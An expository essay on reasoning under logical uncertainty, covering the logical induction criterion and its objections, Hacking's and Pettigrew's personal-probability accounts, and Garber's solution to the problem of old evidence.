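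Similar theorems cover the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this for every program. For any quickly listable sequence of programs that do halt, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "program n halts" on day n tends to 1. If the programs run forever but the theory can't prove it, this probability stays above zero even in the limit. But the probability of "program n halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 for any computable f, however fast it grows.

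The same split appears for the consistency of Peano arithmetic. The inductor comes to expect no contradiction among proofs of up to f(n) symbols, but its credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, never approaches 1. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so non-dogmatism applies to that sentence.

### Digits of pi and calibration

Some sequences mix true and false sentences with no pattern that an efficient program could find. Let A_1, A_2, ... be sentences that the theory can each prove or disprove, such as "the digit of pi at position k_n is a 7", where the positions k_n grow too fast for anyone to compute the digits in time. An efficient program gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, which may depend continuously on the market's prices, and the weights must add up to infinity. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted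 fraction of true sentences tends to p under every such weighting. In that case P_n(A_n), the logical inductor's price for A_n on day n, also tends to p.

To see why, let p be 10% and suppose that the price fell below 8 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 8 cents and the deductive process had settled its previous purchase. These purchases are a weighting, so about a tenth of them must pay out. Over a thousand purchases, the trader would spend at most $80 and collect about $100. It never has more than one unsettled share, so its possible losses are limited, while its gains can grow without limit. Provability induction is the special case in which p is 1.

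This theorem implies that a logical inductor gives a late digit of pi about a 10% chance of being a 7, if no weighting of this kind can predict the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that condition without proving it.

Calibration holds in a weaker form. Suppose the price of A_n on day n is about 80 cents infinitely often. If the fraction of truths among those sentences converges, it converges to about 80%. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues explain the convergence condition with sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a cluster are true or false together, depending on one unpredictable digit. A credence of one half is right for each sentence, but a reasoner who assigns it looks badly calibrated after a cluster of a billion truths. For sequences like this, they prove that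 the average error goes to zero if an efficient program can determine whether each chosen sentence is true before the market prices the next.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because a reasoner whose "80%" claims are true too rarely can improve its record by also saying "80%" about things it is sure are true. So Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no efficient weighting can pick out sentences whose prices are consistently too high or consistently too low, as long as the fraction of those sentences that are true converges.

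### Prices for claims about the prices

The market also has prices for claims about its own prices. As n grows, the day-n price of "P_n(A_n) is between 0.6 and 0.7" approaches 1 on days when the claim is true and 0 on days when it is false, except when P_n(A_n) is too close to 0.6 or 0.7. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, that price approaches 80 cents, as the defensive forecasts approached 50% in the rain example.

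Trust in one's future credences is harder to define. A natural condition is that today's credence should equal the credence one expects to have tomorrow. Logical inductors come to satisfy this condition, but Garrabrant and colleagues show in their shorter account that it is not enough for trust. Suppose a reasoner gives A a credence of one half, and expects to become certain of A if A is false and certain of not-A if A is true. Her expected future credence is also one half, so she meets the condition, yet she doesn't trust her future self.

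The stronger condition is roughly

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) > p) ≥ p.

A reasoner trusts her future beliefs if learning that she will later be more than 95% confident of A makes her at least 95% confident now. Logical inductors come to satisfy a version of this condition with a blurred threshold. A sharp threshold p would be a mistake, because A might be the claim that the inductor's later probability for A will be below p. Learning that this probability will be above p would then show that A is false. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal theory that contains enough arithmetic can't trust itself in the corresponding way, because it can't prove that everything it proves is true.

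### The seventeen requirements

Garrabrant and colleagues collect 17 requirements that earlier writers had placed on reasoning about logic, or that their work suggests.

| | Requirement | Earlier source | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An algorithm can compute the credences | Good, 1950 | Met by design |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | Gaifman, 1964 | Met |
| 3 | Approximate coherence before the limit | Good, 1950 | Met |
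| 4 | Credences match the frequency of similar truths | Savage, 1967 | Met |
| 5 | Calibration | Pascal | Met |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | Carnap, 1962 | Met |
| 7 | Non-dogmatism about infinite lists of axioms | Demski, 2012 | Met |
| 8 | Domination of the universal semimeasure | Solomonoff, 1964 | Met |
| 9 | Approximate agreement with Bayes' theorem | Good, 1950 | Met |
| 10 | Knowing what one knows | Hintikka, 1962 | Met |
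| 11 | Trust in one's future credences | Hilbert, 1902 | Met |
| 12 | No Dutch book in practice | Hacking, 1967; Eells, 1990 | Met by design |
| 13 | Certainty of a general claim after seeing all its instances | Gaifman, 1964 | Failed |
| 14 | Efficiency | Simon, 1982; Aaronson, 2013 | Failed |
| 15 | Thinking directed at the decision in hand | Savage, 1967 | Failed |
| 16 | Sensible answers about impossible suppositions | Cohen, 1990 | Unclear |
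| 17 | Credit to new theories for explaining old evidence | Glymour, 1980 | Unclear |

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only requirements 1 and 12, and requirements 2 through 11 followed. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning, much as the Dutch book argument gains support from the number of sensible rules it yields.

Requirement 9 rests on a theorem about conditional prices. The price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. By the theorem, conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom in this way produces a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. Early prices can be inconsistent. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, the ratio would make A 1,200% likely given B, so the definition caps it at 1.

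Any method that meets the first two requirements, computability and coherence in the limit, must fail requirement 13. The failures on 14 and 15 are specific to the algorithm, which is far too slow for practical use and cannot concentrate on a particular conjecture of interest.

Fermat's last theorem illustrates requirement 16. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if the theorem were false, some elliptic curves would be non-modular. Now that the theorem has been proved, anything follows from its being false. A logical inductor's prices given "Fermat's last theorem is false" may well be sensible before the deductive process reaches the proof. But these conditional prices are calculated by dividing by the price of the supposition, which goes to zero, and no theorem guarantees what happens to the ratios. On requirement 17, logical inductors keep finding new patterns in old data, but only by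 running through every efficient method of looking for them.

Many entries marked "met" are generous. Garrabrant and colleagues first stated requirement 6 as forbidding extreme credence in anything without a proof or a refutation. They later acknowledge that logical inductors break this rule on particular days and obey it only in the limit. They also say that there is ample room to disagree about requirements met only asymptotically.

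### Guarantees without dates

The main objection to the criterion is based on a theorem about it, closure under finite perturbations. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of taking a logical inductor and changing its prices to zero for every sentence on day 23. The result is still a logical inductor, because a trader can buy only finitely many shares that day. The change therefore adds only a finite amount to the trader's gains, and exploitation requires unlimited gains.

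A logical inductor can have any credences at all for its first million days. Eighty years is fewer than 30,000 days, so any credences a person could have over a lifetime, one set per day, could be the beginning of a logical inductor. Someone can therefore be 99% sure today that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7, or be more confident of A than of "A or B", without violating the logical induction criterion. A theory that lets agents respect only the logic they have already worked out wouldn't rule out these credences either. The logical induction criterion does rule out an endless series of them, but it can't be used to show that an actual person is being irrational now.

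The theorems don't establish when the good behaviour begins. Garrabrant and colleagues call a credence "timely" if the nth sentence has roughly the right price on day n for all n beyond some N, and they put no bound on N. For provable sentences in general, no computable bound exists. Suppose you could compute, for any sentence and any price below a dollar, a day after which the sentence would stay above that price if it were provable. You could then search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a later day on which its price was too low. By non-dogmatism, one search would have to succeed, so you could decide what is provable, which is impossible. The argument uses only computability, certainty about theorems in the limit and non-dogmatism, so any other method with those features has the same problem. Useful bounds may still exist for narrower classes of sentences, but the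 criterion alone doesn't provide them.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede most of this. They describe the convergence bounds as poor and their account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They ask readers to compare it with Solomonoff's theory, which is uncomputable but shares with many practical methods the basic scheme of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity. Solomonoff's forecaster is open to a similar objection, since a suitable choice of the underlying computer can make its first million predictions almost anything. But it has a limit on its total error relative to any computable forecaster, and the logical induction criterion sets no such limit.

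The logical induction algorithm caps the total winnings of every trader, and it produces a definite price for each sentence on each day once someone has fixed the order in which it lists traders and candidate prices. If we replaced its prices on day 23 with bad ones, the result would still be a logical inductor, but it would be a different algorithm. One could therefore judge a person's credences against the algorithm's prices. But the order of the list is arbitrary, a different order gives different early prices, and the caps run to billions of dollars for traders only a little way down the list.

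Another reply strengthens the criterion. The original version requires a market to withstand traders relative to only one deductive process. A program with the theorems of Peano arithmetic built in could ignore its input and still pass for a process that lists those theorems, though it would learn nothing from any other process. The universal form of the criterion applies to a method that takes the deductive process as input, and requires the method to pass for every such process. The published algorithm does. This form judges a method of arriving at credences rather than a series of credences, and a person can have such a method today. A method fails if, for every late digit of pi, it forever prices the claim that the digit is a 7 at 99 cents. But a method passes even if it prices everything at zero for its first million days and only then starts to run the published algorithm.

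The criterion also rejects some credences that look perfect. An agent who holds the limiting credences P_∞ from the first day is certain of every theorem at once, but a trader can exploit it. On day n, the trader sells the agent n true sums for $1 each, so it can't lose. The sums are very long versions of "1 + 1 = 2", each too long to appear in any proof of n characters. The deductive process hasn't yet output any of them, so some plausible world makes them all false, and in that world the trader is at least n dollars ahead. These profits vanish as the proofs come in, but the trader sells more sums each day, and exploitation is defined by the highest value its plausible gains ever reach, which here has no limit. The criterion therefore measures how well credences respond to a particular supply of proofs rather than how close they are to the truth.

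## Coherence judged by what the agent knows: Hacking and his successors

Ian Hacking relaxed the Dutch book argument in a different way half a century before logical induction. His *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) keeps the rule that a single sure loss makes credences irrational, but counts a loss as sure only if the agent knows enough to foresee it. Unlike the logical induction criterion, Hacking's theory can therefore be used to assess someone's credences on a single day.

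### Hacking's weaker axioms

Hacking begins by writing the axioms of probability in terms of what is possible. The philosopher Ellery Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, restates them roughly like this:

1. P(A) ≥ 0, for every A.
2. P(A) = 1, if not-A is not possible.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if "A and B" is not possible.

If "possible" means logically possible, these are the usual axioms. Hacking takes it to mean personally possible, and a sentence is personally possible for someone who doesn't know that it is false. She has to be certain only of what she knows, and her credence in "A or B" has to equal the sum of her credences in A and B only when she knows that A and B exclude each other. If she doesn't know the 87,653rd digit of pi, her credence that it is a 7 can be 1/10. But her credences in "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" must add up to 1, because she knows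 that exactly one of them is true.

This theory assigns credences to sentences, because a person can easily know one sentence without knowing another that is logically equivalent to it. This could not happen with propositions as philosophers usually understand them, since they count logically equivalent propositions as the same proposition.

How much the new axioms demand depends on what it takes to know something. If people knew whatever follows from their knowledge by modus ponens, the rule that takes us from A and "if A then B" to B, chains of such steps would bring omniscience back, as they did with the requirement to accept every simple inference. Hacking therefore denies that people always know what follows by even one such step. A man can know p, know "if p then q" and know that modus ponens is valid, yet not know q, "simply because he has not thought of putting them together". Hacking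 calls this the examiner's view of knowledge.

Hacking changes the Dutch book argument accordingly. In the usual version, the bookie knows no more than the agent about the world but may be much better at logic. Hacking treats ignorance of logic like ignorance of any other fact, so his bookie can't know more than the agent about logic or the world. A bookie who has calculated the digit of pi being bet on is disqualified, just like one who has seen the coin land.

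### Incoherence that nobody has noticed

Eells thinks this goes too far. Carol, from the earlier example, had credences of 0.3 in X, 0.3 in Y and 0.8 in "X or Y". If she hasn't noticed that they are incoherent, then a bookie who knows no more than she does hasn't noticed either, and so can't know which bets to offer her. Eells concludes that, under Hacking's theory, people are rational as long as they are unaware of being incoherent. The standard therefore depends on what each agent has noticed, and someone who never thinks about how her beliefs are related always meets it.

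Eells would rather draw the line by complexity. A rational person would have to recognise simple logical facts but could miss complicated ones, or perhaps rationality would come in degrees, depending on where the line falls for a given person. Eells doesn't say how to measure complexity.

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, endorse the objection and call Hacking's principles "extremely weak". They describe an employee who wants to ask for a pay rise and knows that the boss is generous only on days when she cycles to work. The boss's bike isn't in the rack, so the employee decides to wait. People reason like this all the time, but Hacking's theory never requires anyone to draw even such a trivial inference.

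Hacking expected this complaint. He replied that the Dutch book argument had served to "club a man into reasoning", and that there might be a better club. Skipper and Bjerring take the better club to be the bookie with limited knowledge, but that bookie does not help against Eells's objection. Pettigrew credits Hacking with a different answer, which does not require a bookie and is based on a theorem of I. J. Good's about the value of information.

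Later writers also changed the test itself, asking whether the agent's credences fit the worlds she has left open instead of what a bookie would know. Carol understands "or", so she has ruled out every world where "X or Y" is true and both X and Y are false. No way of dividing her confidence among the remaining worlds gives 0.3 to X, 0.3 to Y and 0.8 to "X or Y", so she is incoherent whether or not she has noticed. Under this test, her credences still need not respect logical facts she hasn't worked out, so part of Eells's objection remains.

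### From bets to accuracy

In *Rational Illogicality*, Robert Williams uses the accuracy argument to reach a similar theory, starting from people who disagree about logic itself. Let L be the liar sentence, "L is not true". A short argument leads from "L or not-L" to the contradiction "L and not-L". Ada gives up classical logic and has credence 0 in "L or not-L". Beth keeps classical logic, rejects a different step in the argument and has credence 1. A listener can't tell which of them is right and settles on 0.5. Ada and Beth both think rationality requires a credence of 0 or 1, so if the listener trusts them on that point, he must regard his own credence as irrational.

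Now suppose that Ada thinks Valentin is in the kitchen and Beth thinks he is in the garden. The listener's credence is again 0.5, and nobody objects. It is a reasonable response to not knowing the facts, even though another credence would match them better. Williams thinks we should treat the dispute about logic the same way. The logical facts determine which credences would be accurate, but a rational person can be unsure of those facts.

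The accuracy argument has room for this. In its original form, it condemns a set of credences if some other set is closer to the truth in every logically possible world. Williams argues that this makes someone irrational only if the other set must be more accurate by her own lights, which means in every world that she takes to be open. For the listener, these include worlds where Ada is right. The requirement that survives, which Williams calls doxastic probabilism, is that credences be weighted averages of truth values over the open worlds:

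P(A) = k_1 × t(A, w_1) + k_2 × t(A, w_2) + …

Here t(A, w) is 1 if A is true in world w and 0 if A is false. The weights k_1, k_2 and so on are nonnegative and sum to 1. If "L or not-L" has the value 1 in Beth's world and 0 in Ada's, equal weights give the listener's credence of 0.5.

This requirement can apply even when the agent doesn't know the relevant logical fact. Sally has read about some supposed counterexamples to modus ponens and is only 80% confident that it is valid for the English word "if". She is certain of A and of "if A then C", but her credence in C is 0.5. She doesn't know that the rule is valid, so a norm that applied only to known rules would not constrain her credence in C. But she gives a total weight of 0.8 to the worlds where the rule is valid, and C is true in all of them. Her credence in C should therefore be at least 0.8.

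Williams also accepts that people can be irrational with no way of finding out. The proof that a more accurate set of credences exists can rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as the proof for MarketMaker does, and doesn't show how to find the set. Someone who doubts proofs of this kind may never be able to see that her credences are defective. On Williams's view they are still defective, and her failure to notice the incoherence doesn't excuse it.

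### Requirements on reasoning

Dogramaci doubts that anyone could violate doxastic probabilism. Suppose someone gives a one-half chance of rain tomorrow, a one-half chance of snow, and a three-quarters chance of one or the other. Her numbers are incoherent if she thinks it can't both rain and snow, but coherent if she thinks it might. Dogramaci argues that we can tell which worlds are open to a person only from claims about what might be true for her, and that it is therefore always more sensible to suppose that another world is open to her than to call her irrational.

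Dogramaci reports Williams's reply that if a person accepts a particular logic, this could limit the worlds open to her, whatever she says at the moment. But then someone who accepts classical logic must be certain of every classical consequence of her certainties, however remote. Williams grants that this brings back the original problem.

Pettigrew's better answer is that ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate processes. Working through a proof usually does both, but if something goes wrong and a person's credence stays at 0.5, we have no reason to treat the worlds she has ruled out as possible again.

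Dogramaci prefers to follow Hacking in tying the requirements to knowledge, with two amendments. First, they apply to whatever a person is in a position to know, because otherwise she could escape them by refusing to believe things. Nobody is in a position to know Fermat's last theorem without a proof, but Kelly, who knew she was near a grizzly cub, was in a position to know she was in danger. Second, they cover only sentences that the person is considering or ought to be considering, a restriction that comes from Gilbert Harman.

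Dogramaci also thinks that the basic requirements concern how people change their credences. Suppose you are considering p and q, can know that p is true only if q is, and are less confident of q than of p. You must then close the gap because of what you can know, by becoming either more confident of q or less confident of p. Likewise, a detective who can know that either the butler or the maid did it, but not both, must revise her credences in the two so that they add up to 1. Dogramaci calls these norms dynamic. A static norm, such as one of the axioms, covers only the credences a person ends up with, however she reached them.

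These norms answer Eells in the simple cases. Kelly is at fault for missing a one-step consequence of two things she has in mind, even if she never notices her mistake. But Dogramaci leaves "simple consequence" undefined, apart from suggesting that one could list familiar rules such as modus ponens. The norms also give little guidance about sentences that nobody is yet in a position to know. They require a person's credences in the ten possible values of a late digit of pi to add up to 1, but they don't favour 1/10 for each over 0.99 for one.

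### A truth table, row by row

Pettigrew derives one norm, called Personal Probabilism, from both the Dutch book argument and the accuracy argument. It requires a person's credences to be a weighted average of the truth values in her personally possible worlds, which are the worlds her experience and reasoning haven't ruled out. Doxastic probabilism has the same formula, but here the agent is sure that classical logic is correct and unsure what follows from what. A theorem of de Finetti's shows that credences of this form, and no others, are safe from bets that lose money in every personally possible world. A 2009 theorem by Predd and co-authors gives the corresponding result for accuracy.

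The norm becomes stricter as the agent learns. Before she notices that C is the sentence "A or B", she can have any credences in A, B and C. Once she notices, four of her eight worlds remain, and her credence in C must be at least as high as her credence in each of A and B, and no higher than their sum. When she learns that A and B exclude each other, her credence in C must equal that sum.

Pettigrew's logic student shows how this works for a proof in progress. She is checking whether Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is a tautology, and she knows that it is one if all four rows of its truth table come out true. Before she starts, each row might come out true or false as far as she knows, which makes 16 personally possible worlds. Only one of them is logically possible. Suppose that she gives each row a 90% chance of coming out true and treats the rows as independent. Her credence that the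 formula is a tautology is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, and it rises as she works:

| Row | p | q | p → q | (p → q) → p | Whole formula | Credence after this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | T | T | 0.73 |
| 2 | T | F | F | T | T | 0.81 |
| 3 | F | T | T | F | T | 0.90 |
| 4 | F | F | T | F | T | 1 |

Each row rules out half of the remaining worlds, and she rescales the weights of those that are left so that they add up to 1 again. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, applied to a calculation instead of an observation.

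A version of the Dutch book argument supports this way of updating. Suppose she planned to lower her credence to 0.50 if the first row came out true. At the start, a bookie sells her a ticket for 66 cents that pays a dollar if the formula is a tautology. If the first row comes out true, he buys the ticket back for 50 cents and she loses 16 cents. If it comes out false, the ticket is worthless and she loses 66 cents. She therefore loses in every world that was open to her, and the bookie needs to know only her plan to arrange this.

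Sometimes a person learns something that isn't expressed by any sentence she had a credence in. Pettigrew gives an example with credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". These credences match weights of 2/12 on the world where both A and B are true, 1/12 on the one where only A is, 6/12 on the one where only B is, and 3/12 on the one where neither is. If she learns that A and B aren't both true, the first world is ruled out and the other weights grow in proportion. Her credences become 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10. Pettigrew shows that a plan for updating is safe from sure loss if and only if some set of weights on the open worlds yields both the old and the new credences in this way.

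The theory does not require the student to start with 90% for each row. Another student could give each row an even chance, start at about 0.06 and still be at 0.50 after checking three rows. A third could be sure that the rows are either all true or all false, and become certain after checking the first. All three students are coherent and update correctly.

### When ignorance is blameworthy

None of this requires the student to fill in the table. For that, Pettigrew turns to Good's 1967 theorem. Suppose someone will soon have to make a decision and can first get some information at no cost. If she will update properly and then choose what looks best to her, she can never expect to do worse by getting the information first, and she expects to do strictly better if there is some chance that it will change her choice. When information has a cost, she ought to get it if the expected improvement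 is larger than the cost.

Suppose the student will win $10 for saying correctly whether Peirce's law is a tautology. If she answers at once, she will say that it is, and her credence of 0.66 gives her an expected prize of $6.56. If she completes the truth table first, she is sure to win the $10. The table is therefore worth $3.44 to her. If the effort would cost her less than that, Pettigrew can say she is irrational not to complete the table.

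Pettigrew proves a similar result for accuracy, so the argument doesn't depend on prizes. A person expects learning something to make her credences more accurate, though someone must still decide how much effort a given gain in accuracy is worth.

This account serves some of the purposes for which Eells wanted a measure of complexity. A simple tautology takes almost no effort to check, so an agent rarely has an excuse for being unsure of it. The effort also varies from person to person. Someone who has taught De Morgan's laws (the rules for negating "and" and "or") for years has less excuse for doubting them than a student who has just learned truth tables. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power would reason without effort, and so ought to be certain of every logical truth. Such an agent would still need effort to make observations, so it need not know every empirical fact. Smithies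 had defended the same asymmetry between logical and empirical truths on other grounds.

But the expected improvement depends on the person's existing credences. If the student had started out 99% sure, for no good reason, that Peirce's law is a tautology, she would expect to gain only 10 cents from the table. Someone equally sure that it isn't a tautology would also expect to gain only 10 cents by checking, although without checking she would almost certainly give the wrong answer. The more confident people are, the less reason this argument gives them to check, whether or not their confidence has any basis.

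### Personal possibility and plausible worlds

Logical induction also judges bets by the worlds not yet ruled out, but its worlds must obey stricter logical rules than Hacking's. Its "plausible worlds" always obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", so once the deductive process has listed A and "if A then B", B is true in all of them. Hacking's agent can know both statements and still consider not-B possible until she combines them.

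Pettigrew's theory falls in between. A personally possible world can break any rule of logic until the agent rules it out. But suppose she rules out the worlds where A is false, later those where "if A then B" is false, and later still those where both are true and B is false. B is then true in every remaining world, so the theory requires her to be certain of it. Pettigrew says this isn't too demanding, because nobody can rule out every world where B is false without realising it. Hacking's man who hasn't put things together seems to be a counterexample. He could take each of the three steps knowingly and still not realise that together they rule out every world where B is false.

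The bookies differ even more, since Hacking's knows only what the agent knows. A trader in logical induction can use any efficient program, including one that follows a pattern the agent has never thought of, and can wait as long as it takes for a bet to pay. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals like Hacking's relax the laws of probability until someone has proved an implication, but leave open what the probabilities should be before then.

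Learning from experience doesn't fill this gap. Imagine someone who gives a credence of 0.99 to each late digit of pi being a 7. She calculates a thousand of them and finds about a hundred 7s. Because she treats the digits as independent, the correct update leaves her at 0.99 for the next one. She satisfies Personal Probabilism at every step. Good's theorem gives her little reason to calculate the next digit before betting on it, since she is already almost sure of the answer. If 7s keep turning up about a tenth of the time, no logical inductor could keep giving them 0.99 forever, because a trader could keep selling it tickets on the digits for 99 cents.

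Logical induction therefore gives Eells part of what he asked for. Incoherence can count against an agent even if she hasn't noticed it, and whether it does depends on the complexity of the program that finds the bets, not of any single sentence. Bad prices on any finite number of days never count against a logical inductor, so unnoticed incoherence counts only if it goes on without end.

Hacking's approach, especially with Pettigrew's additions, is more useful than the logical induction criterion for judging whether someone is rational on a particular day. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in "if neither A nor B is true, then A is not true". The logical induction criterion would allow her to keep that credence for the rest of her life. On Hacking's approach with Pettigrew's additions, if she has already worked out that the sentence is true, her credence doesn't fit the worlds she still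 considers possible, and she is irrational now. If she hasn't, a moment's thought would settle it, and she is at fault if anything she cares about depends on the answer.

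## Coherence over a limited set of sentences: Garber and Gaifman (2004)

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), shared Hacking's aim. But he thought tying coherence to what the agent knows gave up too much of the mathematics of probability and made the theory depend on the disputed notion of knowledge. He instead required full coherence, but only among the few sentences that matter for the problem at hand. His own problem came from the philosophy of science.

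### Mercury and old evidence

Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts a little with each orbit. Newton's theory attributes most of the shift to the pull of the other planets but leaves about 43 arcseconds per century unexplained. Astronomers had known of a discrepancy since 1859. In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounted for the unexplained amount, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory.

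The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayesians can't make sense of this. On their account, evidence E supports a theory T if P(T given E) is greater than P(T), and Bayes' theorem says that

P(T given E) = P(T) × P(E given T) / P(E).

By 1915 everyone was certain of E, so P(E) = 1. P(E given T) is then also 1, and P(T given E) equals P(T). It seems to follow that known evidence can never support a theory that someone thinks of later.

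One of two puzzles Garber finds here is why we still call Mercury's orbit good evidence for general relativity, although hearing about it again makes nobody more confident. Garber suggests we do so because it would raise our confidence if we didn't already know about it. Eells objects that there may be no fact about what someone would have believed in that case. Knowing the evidence may once have saved the person's life, or people might never have thought of the theory without it.

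Eells prefers to say that E is part of a person's evidence for T if learning E once raised her confidence in T. The order of discovery can then matter. Suppose her credence in T is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 given E, 0.9 given another fact F, and 0.8 given both. If she learns E first, it raises her credence to 0.7 and counts in favour of T. If she learns F first, E then lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.8 and counts against T.

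Garber also asks how an old fact could raise Einstein's own confidence in 1915. He answers that in November of that year, Einstein learned that the theory yields the observed shift. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen this as soon as he wrote down the theory, so his initial credence would already have reflected it. An ordinary physicist who builds a theory specifically to yield E also knows from the start that it does, and Garber agrees that E does not further raise his confidence in the theory.

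If this is right, the assumption of omniscience distorts the Bayesian account of empirical science as well as of mathematics. Garber also finds the assumption absurd in itself. In his view, someone who doesn't know the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than someone who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

### Entailment as an atomic sentence

I. J. Good suggested that someone who discovers that T entails E should raise P(E given T) to 1 and then adjust her other credences until they are coherent. Garber points out that she could do this in several ways. If P(T) is 0.5 and P(T and E) is 0.3, she could lower P(T) to 0.3, raise P(T and E) to 0.5, or raise both to 0.6. Good's rule also doesn't help in the Mercury case, because when E is already certain, P(E given T) is already 1 and she has nothing to adjust.

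Garber wants her to update on the discovery as she would on any observation, so she must have had an intermediate credence in it beforehand. He therefore compares Bayesian theory to a pocket calculator rather than to a robot scientist that speaks a complete language of science. The user enters only the sentences that concern her. In the Mercury case, these are T, E and a third sentence X, which says that T entails E. The calculator treats all three as atomic, ignoring their internal structure just as a truth table ignores what p and q stand for.

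Three atomic sentences can be true or false in eight combinations, and coherence is now judged only against these eight "possible worlds". X is false in half of them, so a bet based on a credence of 0.28 in X loses money in only some of the worlds, even if X is in fact a logical truth.

So far nothing connects X to T and E. Garber adds a condition:

P(T and E and X) = P(T and X).

The condition gives zero probability to the worlds where T and X are true and E is false, so anyone who is certain of T and of X must be certain of E. Garber proves that this doesn't bring omniscience back, even in a language with infinitely many sentences of the form "A entails B". Some coherent assignment meets the condition and gives every such sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction. He also proves that, apart from some special cases, an agent who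 is certain of E can have any intermediate credences in T and X and still become more confident of T on learning X.

Suppose a physicist is certain of E and has a credence of 0.2 in T. She hasn't done the calculation, but she thinks there is a 60% chance that T entails E if T is true, and a 20% chance if T is false. Her credences are:

| | T entails E | T does not entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
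| T true | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| T false | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1 |

Her credence in E is 1 throughout. When the calculation shows that T entails E, only the first column remains, and her credence in T rises from 0.20 to 0.12/0.28, or about 0.43. Had she found that T does not entail E, it would have fallen to 0.08/0.72, or about 0.11.

### Why the discovery should count in favour of T

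The physicist's confidence rises because she thinks X is more likely if T is true than if T is false. If she had given X a probability of 20% in both cases, her credence in T would have stayed at 0.2. Garber admits that he can't say in general when it is reasonable to think X is more likely if T is true. If T were a hypothesis in biology and E were Kepler's laws of planetary motion, there would be no reason to think so.

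In the same year, Richard Jeffrey argued from the assumption that our confidence in T would not fall if we learned only that T implies something definite about Mercury's perihelion, but not whether it implies the right figure. Learning that T implies the wrong figure would reduce our confidence to zero, because T would then be false. Learning that it implies the right figure must therefore raise our confidence, or the average over the two cases would fall.

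Eells shows that the assumption often fails. Someone might have a credence of 0.6 in T and think it equally likely to imply the right figure or a wrong one. If she learns that it implies one or the other, her credence can be at most 0.5, because T is refuted in half of the cases. Contrary to Jeffrey's assumption, her confidence has fallen, yet she might still find it striking if T gave the right figure.

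Eells doubts that any general justification exists, and one of Jeffrey's own examples supports this. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift (the change in light's wavelength as it escapes a gravitational field), that would count against the theory. A theory of acupuncture with that consequence is probably inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory implies everything.

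Garber has shown that a coherent agent can gain confidence from an old fact, but not that she should, because the figures of 60% and 20% come from the physicist and Garber's theory allows almost any others. Glymour made a related complaint when Garber told him of the proposal before *Theory and Evidence* appeared. He agreed that what matters is discovering a connection between theory and evidence, but thought the interesting question was what kind of connection it has to be, which is not settled by degrees of belief.

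### How much logic remains

Garber's agent must still be certain of every tautology in her limited language, however long. Eells objects that this puts the line between required and optional logic in the wrong place. The agent may doubt "Everything that is F is F", because it begins with a quantifier and the calculator treats it as atomic, yet she must be certain of tautologies that would take her longer than a lifetime to check. Adding "all" and "some" to the language would only move the line, since she would still have to be certain of some very hard truths and could still doubt some very easy ones.

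A related oddity is that when A truth-functionally entails B, the agent must be certain of "if A then B" but may doubt that A entails B. Garber replies that this is not a formal contradiction, because "if A then B" means only that a certain combination of A and B is true, while "A entails B" means that it is true as a matter of logic. Anyone bothered by this can add a rule requiring the agent to be certain of both. Eells asks how a person could become certain of all those tautologies except by seeing that they are valid.

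Garber's condition does not determine what X means. He acknowledges in a note that it would hold just as well if X meant "T and E", in which case learning X would simply be learning that T is true. X can't mean that in the table above, because the physicist gives 0.16 to X being true while T is false. Garber leaves the meaning of X to the user, who may also take it to stand for some relation looser than entailment. Eells accepts this, on the grounds that different scientific cases involve different relations.

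### Repairs and rejections

Two proposals from 2015 replace entailment with explanation. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, let X say that T adequately explains E, and bring in a further sentence saying that a rival theory does. Consider a physicist whose credences in T, under each combination, would be:

| | The rival does not explain E | The rival explains E |
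|---|---|---|
| T explains E | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| T does not explain E | 0.3 | 0.1 |

They assume, in effect, that neither figure in the upper row is lower than either figure in the lower row, and that most of the comparisons are strict. Learning that T explains E must then raise her credence in T, whatever weights she gives to the two columns. These assumptions are easier to defend than Jeffrey's because they only require her to think better of theories that explain what they should, although they still don't specify how much better.

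In *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015), Jan Sprenger interprets the probabilities counterfactually. Supposing she did not already know of the shift in Mercury's perihelion, the physicist asks how likely it would be if T were true and explained it, and how likely it would be if T were false. In both proposals, the explanation can make E probable without entailing it. In *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (2019), Kinney accepts Garber's original solution for the sake of argument but argues that the two newer ones are either unsound or poorly motivated.

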